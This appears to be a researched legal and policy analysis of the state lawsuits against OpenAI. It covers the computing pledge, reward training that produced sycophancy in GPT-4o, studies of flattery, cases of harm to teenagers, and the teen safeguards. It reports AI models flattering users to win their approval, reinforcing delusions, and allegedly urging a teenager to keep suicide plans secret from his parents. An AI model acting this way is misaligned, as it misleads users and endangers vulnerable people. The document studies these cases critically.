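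### The computing pledge and the nonprofit mission

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise did not cover computing power it acquired later.

The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His account is first-hand but was not given under oath. Fortune, citing unnamed people, then reported that the team had never received the share of compute it was promised and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests.

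Proving that OpenAI broke the pledge may not prove deception, because a broken promise is generally deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it. OpenAI could also argue that the four years run until July 2027, although disbanding the team seems to weaken that argument. The states would also have trouble showing that the pledge mattered to consumers, since few parents are likely to have chosen a homework tool because of research on superintelligent machines.

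The nonprofit claim raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added a profit-making arm in 2019, and in October 2025 reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept roughly a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. Bernard and Hendrix describe the nonprofit status as "largely abandoned", but OpenAI announced these changes publicly. The states have a better argument if the company kept using its charitable origins to win customers' trust after profit became its priority.

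### What insiders have said

Bernard and Hendrix do not name the whistleblowers whom the states cite. A number of former insiders have made similar criticisms in public, and their statements vary in weight:

- Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing a company where he had led a safety team, but not under oath.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, said in a podcast the same month that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. This is also first-hand and unsworn.
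- William Saunders, a former researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Lying to Congress is a crime, which gives his testimony more weight than a social media post, but this passage is mainly his opinion.
- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in a 2025 deposition about a memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The testimony was sworn, but he had taken much of the memo's material from a colleague.

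Resignations alone are poor evidence. Sutskever left the same week as Leike and said at the time that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Many of the critics also worried that future systems could cause a catastrophe, so their warnings do not show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was hurting teenagers.

The Florida Attorney General's Office makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Emails or test reports could prove this much more convincingly than newspaper stories, which courts generally do not accept as proof of what they report. The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 asked it to preserve relevant documents and not to punish whistleblowing staff, the Iowa Attorney General announced. Their letter concerned the Hugging Face hack, but some of the same records and witnesses could matter in these cases.

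### OpenAI's own warnings

OpenAI can answer that it told people about the risks. It warns beneath the message box that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it tells customers in its terms of use not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. The company also publishes system cards, technical reports on a model's tests and known dangers.

These warnings will help OpenAI only if they reached the people who saw its safety claims and covered the harms the states allege. The FTC's 1983 policy statement says that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, and a parent who reads a reassuring web page is unlikely to look for a technical report. A general warning about mistakes also doesn't tell that parent that a chatbot might encourage self-harm. Iowa alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings, particularly for minors, as Opsahl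 reported. OpenAI also did not publish the GPT-4o system card until August 2024, about three months after it released the model.

The same documents can help a state prove what OpenAI knew. In the GPT-4o card, the company reported that some early testers had used language suggesting an emotional bond with the model, and called for more study of the effects. In August 2025, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Kansas generally has to prove that OpenAI knew of such problems, and it could use both statements against any later, unqualified assurance of safety.

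OpenAI's warnings about the risks are less helpful to a state that accuses the company of concealment, because OpenAI published them. The state would have to argue that OpenAI disclosed the risks to specialists while giving parents a simpler, more comforting account. Surveys of parents, or OpenAI's own research into how customers understood its safety pages, could show whether the warnings made any difference.

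## Sycophancy and imitated feeling as concealed design

Some of the states' deception claims concern what OpenAI did not disclose. The eight states say that the company designed ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable and feign human compassion", according to Bot Mutiny's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Coached Children to Harm Themselves* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes a statement in which Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of posing as a "fake friend". Arizona's hidden-design counts treat such a design as deception by omission.

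To succeed on this theory, a state has to show that OpenAI chose or kept these traits because they keep people using ChatGPT, that the traits make people trust and depend on it, that parents and other customers would want to know this, and that OpenAI hid it. The source of the flattery matters because a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone telling it to.

### How training rewards flattery

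A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. That makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so its developer trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It starts by training the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, in repeated rounds, it has the model answer a prompt, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

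People like to hear that they are right. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written wrong answer to a correct one.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to check the budget for her new café. She has forgotten the rent, so the café would lose money. The chatbot could point this out, or it could congratulate her and say the budget works. An automated checker gives each answer a quality score. It scores the correct answer higher but gives the flattering one some credit for being clear and polite. Each answer also has an approval score, which is the share of users who would press the thumbs-up button. All the numbers are invented.

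| | Correct answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Approval score | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.625 | 0.65 |

When approval makes up 20 per cent of the total score, the correct answer scores well above the flattering one. The flattering answer overtakes it at about 44 per cent, so at 50 per cent training makes flattering answers more common.

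Somebody in this example decided to count thumbs-up clicks and set their weight, but nobody wrote an instruction to flatter the customer. OpenAI can describe that decision as a mistake in a difficult calculation, while the states can describe it as a design choice.

### The April 2025 update

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. On the 24th, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, and finished the next day. It was one of a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it.

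Users quickly noticed the updated model's sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI later acknowledged that besides praising people excessively, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

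Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had been in general use for less than a week.

In the first of its two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin".

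A much fuller account from OpenAI followed on 2 May. The company had combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases.

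The pre-release review had almost entirely missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI later called its decision to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease "the wrong call".

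OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, to test for sycophancy and to announce even minor updates. The states can use these admissions without finding a whistleblower, because they come from OpenAI itself. But OpenAI admitted to a failed review, not to a plan to make people dependent.

### How often chatbots flatter people

Researchers at Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University made the most detailed measurements of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

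Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. In another set of prompts, users described doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed these actions 47 per cent of the time on average.

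For the harmful actions and the general advice questions, the researchers based these rates only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and left out the many that did neither. The typical model had 1,432 usable replies to the 6,560 harmful statements, so the endorsement rate of nearly half for ChatGPT and its rivals applies only to those replies, not to the full set. The human comparison also relied heavily on popular Reddit comments, and Reddit users may be harsher than a friend would be. When the researchers tried other ways of counting, the models still endorsed users more often than people did.

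A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. In 2025, Esben Kran and colleagues tested 14 models with DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts designed to bring out dark patterns. They found sycophancy in 13 per cent of conversations, the lowest rate of the six patterns tested. Kran's team counted uncritical support of a user's beliefs, whereas Cheng's team counted approval of a user's actions. A state that tells a jury how often ChatGPT flatters people will have to say which definition it is using.

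Florida relies on weaker evidence in its own suit. According to PPC Land, it cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The newspaper used conversations that people had chosen to share, which may not be typical, and "yes" is often the right answer.

OpenAI's models appear to have improved after the April episode. The company introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 with changes meant to reduce sycophancy, and Fortune (2025) reported that some users complained the changes had gone too far. OpenAI said that in its own tests, using prompts written to provoke flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent with the earlier model to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5. GPT-5 is also the newest OpenAI model that Cheng's team tested, and OpenAI has released several since. None of these figures therefore measures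 how much ChatGPT was flattering people when the states sued in October 2026, and a judge considering an injunction would need newer ones.

### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a quarrel, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

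Compared with people who had talked to the critical chatbot, those who had talked to the supportive one were surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. The live experiment found noticeable shifts for a single conversation, but it had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism.

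In an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the supportive replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the supportive chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more, and reported being 13 per cent more likely to use it again. This is the best experimental support for the states' claim that agreement builds trust. It is weaker support for a claim of dependence, because saying that you would use a chatbot again does not show that you would be unable to stop, and none of the participants were children.

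A study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab bears more directly on dependence. It appeared in March 2025, a month before the faulty update. The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most also tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

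Neither study gives much support to the allegation about imitated feeling in particular. Cheng's team rewrote some replies in the warm, informal style of a close friend. The style made no significant difference to people's judgement of the quarrel or their willingness to make up, and only modestly affected how they saw the chatbot. In the MIT study, an emotionally expressive voice did not make people more dependent than plain text did. Teenagers or people in distress may react differently, but the states would need evidence from those groups.

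### Defect or decision

OpenAI has a good argument that sycophancy was a defect. Its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company withdrew the April update within days and gave a technical account of the failure. Willison compared that account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Other companies' models also flattered users in Cheng's study, which suggests that flattery is a common side effect of how developers train chatbots.

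Florida calls sycophancy a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI built the model to "maximize engagement" and engineered phrases such as "here with you" to mimic empathy. Another private suit, quoted by Fortune, calls the model "deliberately engineered to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic". These are all allegations and do not by themselves prove intent.

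It is easier to prove that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT imitate feeling. When the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated a voice that could laugh, sing and sound excited, and presented this as an attraction. In October 2025 Altman wrote that ChatGPT should be able to "act like a friend" for users who wanted that, but not because the company was "usage-maxxing", or trying to increase use for its own sake.

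So the states' clearest evidence of intent concerns ChatGPT's human-like manner, but the experiments give them the least reason to call that harmful. There is decent evidence that sycophancy distorts judgement, though the best-documented episode of it looks like an accident.

A state can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing that OpenAI kept a flaw after finding it. The withdrawal in April 2025 restored the previous version of GPT-4o, and staff had already been discussing that version's sycophancy. (Cheng's team took the flattering replies for its imagined quarrels from an even earlier version, released in November 2024.) When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, users attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

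That decision is hard to describe as a training accident, because by then OpenAI knew about the flattery and had a less flattering model ready. OpenAI could still say that it was giving adults a product they had openly asked for. Much would depend on whether it had warned those subscribers that the model tended to agree with them.

### Whether engagement drove the design

Bernard and Hendrix note that the states present the sycophancy of "some of OpenAI's models" as evidence of an effort to increase engagement (how often and how long people use a product), much as states had argued against social media companies. Proof of this motive would considerably strengthen the states' case, because it would show that the models' pleasant manner was a sales technique that customers did not know about.

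OpenAI has denied that it works this way. In August 2025, it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. In the same post, it said it did look at whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed the product was useful. Return rates alone do not show whether users are satisfied or dependent. In its account of the April update, OpenAI also lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests.

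The New York Times published the most damaging report on this point in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that users who tried the April update before its release were more likely to come back every day, and that this had counted in the update's favour. It also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

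If OpenAI's internal messages confirm this, the states will have nearly direct evidence that usage influenced decisions about ChatGPT's personality. The report would still not show that anyone wanted users to become dependent, since almost every company wants its customers to return and a 5 per cent target is ordinary.

OpenAI has financial reasons both to encourage and to limit heavy use. Social media companies earn more from advertising the longer people scroll, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand. Since OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every reply, long emotional conversations could reduce its profit. But people who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, which gave it a more direct interest in heavy use, but it had trained GPT-4o long before that.

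### What parents and users knew

A hidden design supports a deception claim only if it would have mattered to consumers. The FTC's 1983 policy statement treats omissions as important if they significantly involve health or safety. A parent would probably want to know that a chatbot tends to agree with a troubled teenager, particularly if the parent thinks of it as a homework tool. It is less obvious that adult users would have cared. The subscribers who demanded GPT-4o back in August 2025 had used it for months, and many had read that it was sycophantic, so a warning would probably not have put them off.

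Users can see that ChatGPT's tone is friendly, but sycophancy is harder to spot because a user who is told she is right has no second answer to compare. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. This helps the states considerably because it suggests that ordinary users cannot detect sycophancy and would depend on the company to disclose it.

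A label telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough. In one of the team's experiments, flattering replies affected participants about equally whether they believed a person or an AI had written them. A useful warning would have to say that ChatGPT may agree with people when they are wrong.

By May 2025 OpenAI had said roughly that in public. Its post-mortem is still on its website, and newspapers covered the episode widely. A claim that the company concealed sycophancy altogether after that date looks weak. The states would do better with one of three narrower arguments:

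- Before April 2025, staff were discussing the risk while the public heard little about it.
- From 24 to 28 April 2025, OpenAI changed the personality of a product with hundreds of millions of users without telling them. This is a clear omission, but it was short and OpenAI soon admitted it.
- After May 2025, OpenAI may have disclosed the flaw but not the reason for it. In its post-mortem it wrote that test users had "liked" the update, and did not mention that they had come back more often. If the New York Times is right, that is the sort of fact that Arizona says the company hid.

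The last argument fits Arizona's theory best, because the state alleges that OpenAI concealed both the sycophancy and its use to create dependence. Proving it would also take the most evidence from inside the company. States with laws that directly target such features, like Montana's privacy statute, may not have to prove concealment.

### The attorneys general's warning of December 2025

On 9 December 2025, ten months before the suits, Attorneys General (2025) wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, and counted replies that imitate a human being. They linked such outputs to several deaths, citing mostly news reports and lawsuits, and called them dark patterns that could violate state law.

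The letter contained 16 demands and asked for a commitment by 16 January 2026. It demanded that the companies test for sycophancy before releasing a model, recall products they could not fix and permanently display a warning on the screen where users type. It also demanded that they separate safety decisions from revenue decisions and tell users directly if they had been exposed to harmful flattery. OpenAI replied publicly that it was reviewing the letter and "shares their concerns", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

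Forty-two attorneys general signed the letter. The Iowa Attorney General's Office listed Iowa, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana and West Virginia among them, but not Arizona, Kansas or Nebraska. Arizona and Nebraska had signed the August 2025 letter about children and chatbots, which raised emotionally manipulative behaviour, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Kansas signed neither letter, but it should still be able to use both, because what matters is what OpenAI had learned, regardless of who told it. Kansas may need the letters more than the other states do because of what its statute requires it to prove about OpenAI's knowledge.

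As evidence of what OpenAI knew, the December letter adds a date and some detail to what the company had already admitted in May. After receiving it, OpenAI could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the alleged link between flattery and harm, or never to have considered an on-screen warning. But a letter from prosecutors does not prove that its contents are true, and OpenAI did not break the law merely by declining some of the demands.

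The letter could hurt the states' claim that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic, because five of the eight officials now suing signed it. In it, the attorneys general explained that giving too much weight to thumbs-up clicks can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". They cited OpenAI's post-mortem for this and borrowed some of its wording for their own definition.

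The states can answer that a flaw stops being an accident once a company knows about it and leaves it in place. To prove that OpenAI did this, they would need the results of its 2026 sycophancy tests and the messages in which staff decided what to do about them.

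## The alleged harms to children and vulnerable users, and OpenAI's safeguards

The states link ChatGPT's agreeable manner to injuries and deaths. Bernard and Hendrix found that the examples in the complaints mostly involve physical harm or things that can lead to it, though the states also mention damage to users' critical thinking.

At least two of Iowa's examples come from parents who have sued OpenAI themselves. The company now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, and California's courts have combined many of them into one proceeding. Chat logs are usually the main evidence in such cases. They can show exactly what someone read before a crisis, but the public has mostly seen only extracts that one side chose to release.

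### Suicide and self-harm

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Florida uses his death to illustrate "the danger to minors" in its suit, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

The parents say that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it that he wanted to die. They allege that it discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a farewell note. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in.

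If both figures are accurate, the flags are more damaging to OpenAI than the mentions. The count of mentions may include some good answers, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The flags would mean that OpenAI's own software had detected the danger while the conversations went on.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that his parents had quoted selectively from the logs. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The company gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. Both could be partly true, because a chatbot that recommends help can still do harm in other replies.

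The parents later also alleged that OpenAI's rules for its models once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, but that in May 2024 the company changed them to require it to stay in the conversation and be supportive. OpenAI publishes such rules, so the change should be easy to check. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, since a clinician might also advise against abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager.

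### Drug and medical advice

Iowa's petition also cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, as Opsahl reported. Their son, Sam Nelson, died in California in May 2025. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, read chat logs his mother supplied. It reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT refused his first question about drug doses, in late 2023, but later discussed doses and combinations with him. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to handle such requests safely and encourage people to get help.

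Causation may be easier to show in this case than in Adam Raine's. If someone asks whether a mixture is safe, is told that it is, and then takes it, he has acted on a mistaken belief that the answer gave him. Nelson's parents would still have to show that the log contains such an answer and that he would have behaved differently without it. Nelson had been asking about drugs for 18 months and might have taken the risk anyway.

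A well-documented injury proves little about ChatGPT's role without the chat log. In August 2025, doctors in Washington state described a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with a toxic chemical for three months. He told them he had consulted ChatGPT, but they never saw the conversation. ChatGPT might have suggested the substitute for cleaning rather than for eating.

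### Violence against other people

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading the ChatGPT logs of Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the attack. Uthmeier has alleged that ChatGPT gave Ikner practical advice beforehand. Uthmeier's lawsuit also cites the killing of two students at the University of South Florida, the Washington Examiner reported.

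OpenAI told the newspaper that ChatGPT was not responsible for the Florida State shooting and had only given "factual responses to questions", using information widely available online. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that ChatGPT made the attack possible, but a weaker one to the claim that it should have detected where the questions were leading, because individually harmless questions can together reveal a plan.

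OpenAI had already banned the account of an attacker who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported that the ban came eight months before the attack, over violent conversations, and that employees had debated whether to call the police. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said the account had not met its threshold for telling the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

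### Reinforced delusions

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about what he came to believe was a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked it dozens of times whether he was deluded, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him that the theory was almost certainly wrong.

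Brooks is now suing OpenAI too, but his case stands out because he released the whole chat log. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran 200 of ChatGPT's messages from the log through classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had helped to develop. The classifiers, which OpenAI could have run during the conversation, labelled more than 85 per cent of the messages as unwavering agreement with the user.

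In the most serious case of this kind, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that she was conspiring against him. The case is harder to interpret than the others because Soelberg had a history of mental illness before his conversations with ChatGPT, and his family has seen only some of them. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and calm people down.

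### Secrecy from parents

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. Adam Raine's parents make the same accusation. They say that when he wanted his family to discover what he was planning, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

More recent evidence is mixed. In the summer of 2026, researchers from Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, reported that ChatGPT encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94 per cent of conversations about a crisis. In another test, it refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother.

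But when a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then wrote that it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to tell no one, it agreed to erase the details from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. It also assured another tester that it would not contact her parents, although her account allowed OpenAI's system to alert them.

Some privacy from parents may protect a child. One of the testers' characters had an abusive father and wrote that she would be in danger if he found out. A state that wants ChatGPT to tell parents more will have to specify what the chatbot should do when a parent is abusive.

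### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users had conversations in a typical week that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent for those who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people a week, and the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania was about 560,000. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the 0.15 per cent share had stayed the same, it would have represented at least 1.5 million people a week.

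OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect, and that its estimates might change. The categories overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. The company did not say how many of these people were under 18 or lived in any particular state.

A share of 0.15 per cent is not obviously high. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20 per cent of high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. The two figures cover different periods and different people, but the survey suggests that any service used by most teenagers will have many users at risk of suicide.

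The Institute's survey found that 67 per cent of American children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, and 40 per cent of all those surveyed mentioned ChatGPT. In a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, published in November 2025 by researchers led by the RAND Corporation, 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93 per cent said the advice had helped. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users come to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, which is compatible with these findings because the same teenager can use it for both schoolwork and emotional advice.

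The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also tested chatbot replies to prompts about mental health, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53 per cent) harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. However, the group sent its prompts through the interface that software developers use, so the figure does not measure the effect of the protections that OpenAI attaches to teenagers' accounts.

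Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often missed signs of a crisis when a user scattered them through a conversation. The chatbots offered medical explanations or general advice when they should have referred the teenager to a professional. The group tested four chatbots with Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab, according to CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health*. These tests measure bad replies, and nobody knows how many such replies lead to an injury.

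### Whether ChatGPT caused the harm

The individual cases have no comparison group. They cover people who used ChatGPT and came to harm, but not people who used it in the same state of mind and recovered, or people who came to harm without using it.

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them, so the fact that someone who died had used it is, by itself, little evidence that it contributed. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year. This calculation is rough because ChatGPT's users differ in age and wealth from the world's population.

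Distress may also lead people to use the chatbot, and the OpenAI and MIT study of 981 adults could not rule this out. ChatGPT may prevent some deaths by persuading people to call a hotline, but lawsuits rarely include these cases.

OpenAI could answer part of the question with records it already has from its A/B tests. If signs of crisis became more common among users given a new version, that version would be the likely cause, because users were assigned to it at random. OpenAI could also make a rougher comparison of the same users before, during and after the few days of the flattering update in April 2025. It could also compare users just before and just after they turn 18, when the teenage protections end but little else about them has changed.

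Such comparisons would show whether one version of ChatGPT is more dangerous than another. To find out whether teenagers would be better off without any chatbot, researchers would need to match chat logs to medical records, with consent from users or their families. They could then compare people who had a crisis with similar people who did not, or compare each person's use just before a crisis with their use in calmer months. The Institute has asked OpenAI to share data and the results of its internal safety assessments with independent evaluators.

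To decide whether particular replies made a difference in one death, a jury can read the chat log in order and hear from doctors and family. It does not need a population study. Causation matters to the states' negligence and unfairness claims but not to their deception claims.

### How the safeguards work

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range when they open an account. The teen version is ordinary ChatGPT with added settings, instructions, detection software and interface features. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

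According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers can still make its style warmer and more enthusiastic, as the Youth AI Safety Institute pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Other features encourage them to work through their homework instead of copying the answer.

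If a minor claims to be 19, her protection depends on age prediction, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026. The software estimates her age from signals such as the topics she discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and the age of her account. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that this can take up to two weeks. In the meantime she gets some extra protection, but less than in ChatGPT for Teens. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can verify their age to have the restrictions removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

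OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. Parents can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and limit some features, but they cannot read the teenager's conversations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, in which case OpenAI notifies the parents.

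Parents with linked accounts also receive an alert if OpenAI's system detects a serious risk. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in September 2026. Parents who never link an account get no alerts. OpenAI also does not check at sign-up that a teenager has the parental permission its rules require.

The last safeguard is the break reminder, a message that encourages her to step away after a long session.

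### Common Sense Media's tests

When OpenAI announced the new product, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since 13 July. From 25 August to 28 September, it repeated the same prompts on accounts with the new protections. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each period. On 7 October, a week before the eight states sued, it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

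In the tests, ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, generally did not give instructions for self-harm, and often gave advice the Institute's psychiatrists considered sound. It was less reliable at referring teenagers to crisis resources. Before the tests, three child psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for such a resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service.

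| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource for about 52 of the 201 prompts (26 per cent). The Youth AI Safety Institute wants chatbots to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures, because missing one could be fatal. ChatGPT fell below that threshold for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania.

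It is less certain whether the new product made ChatGPT worse. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The Institute acknowledged that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The averages hide large differences between topics. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on drug use.

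OpenAI told Fried that its larger data set showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. An increase in the total could mean that more teenagers were talking about a crisis. To answer the Institute, OpenAI would have to publish the share of such conversations in which ChatGPT offered a hotline.

#### Parental alerts

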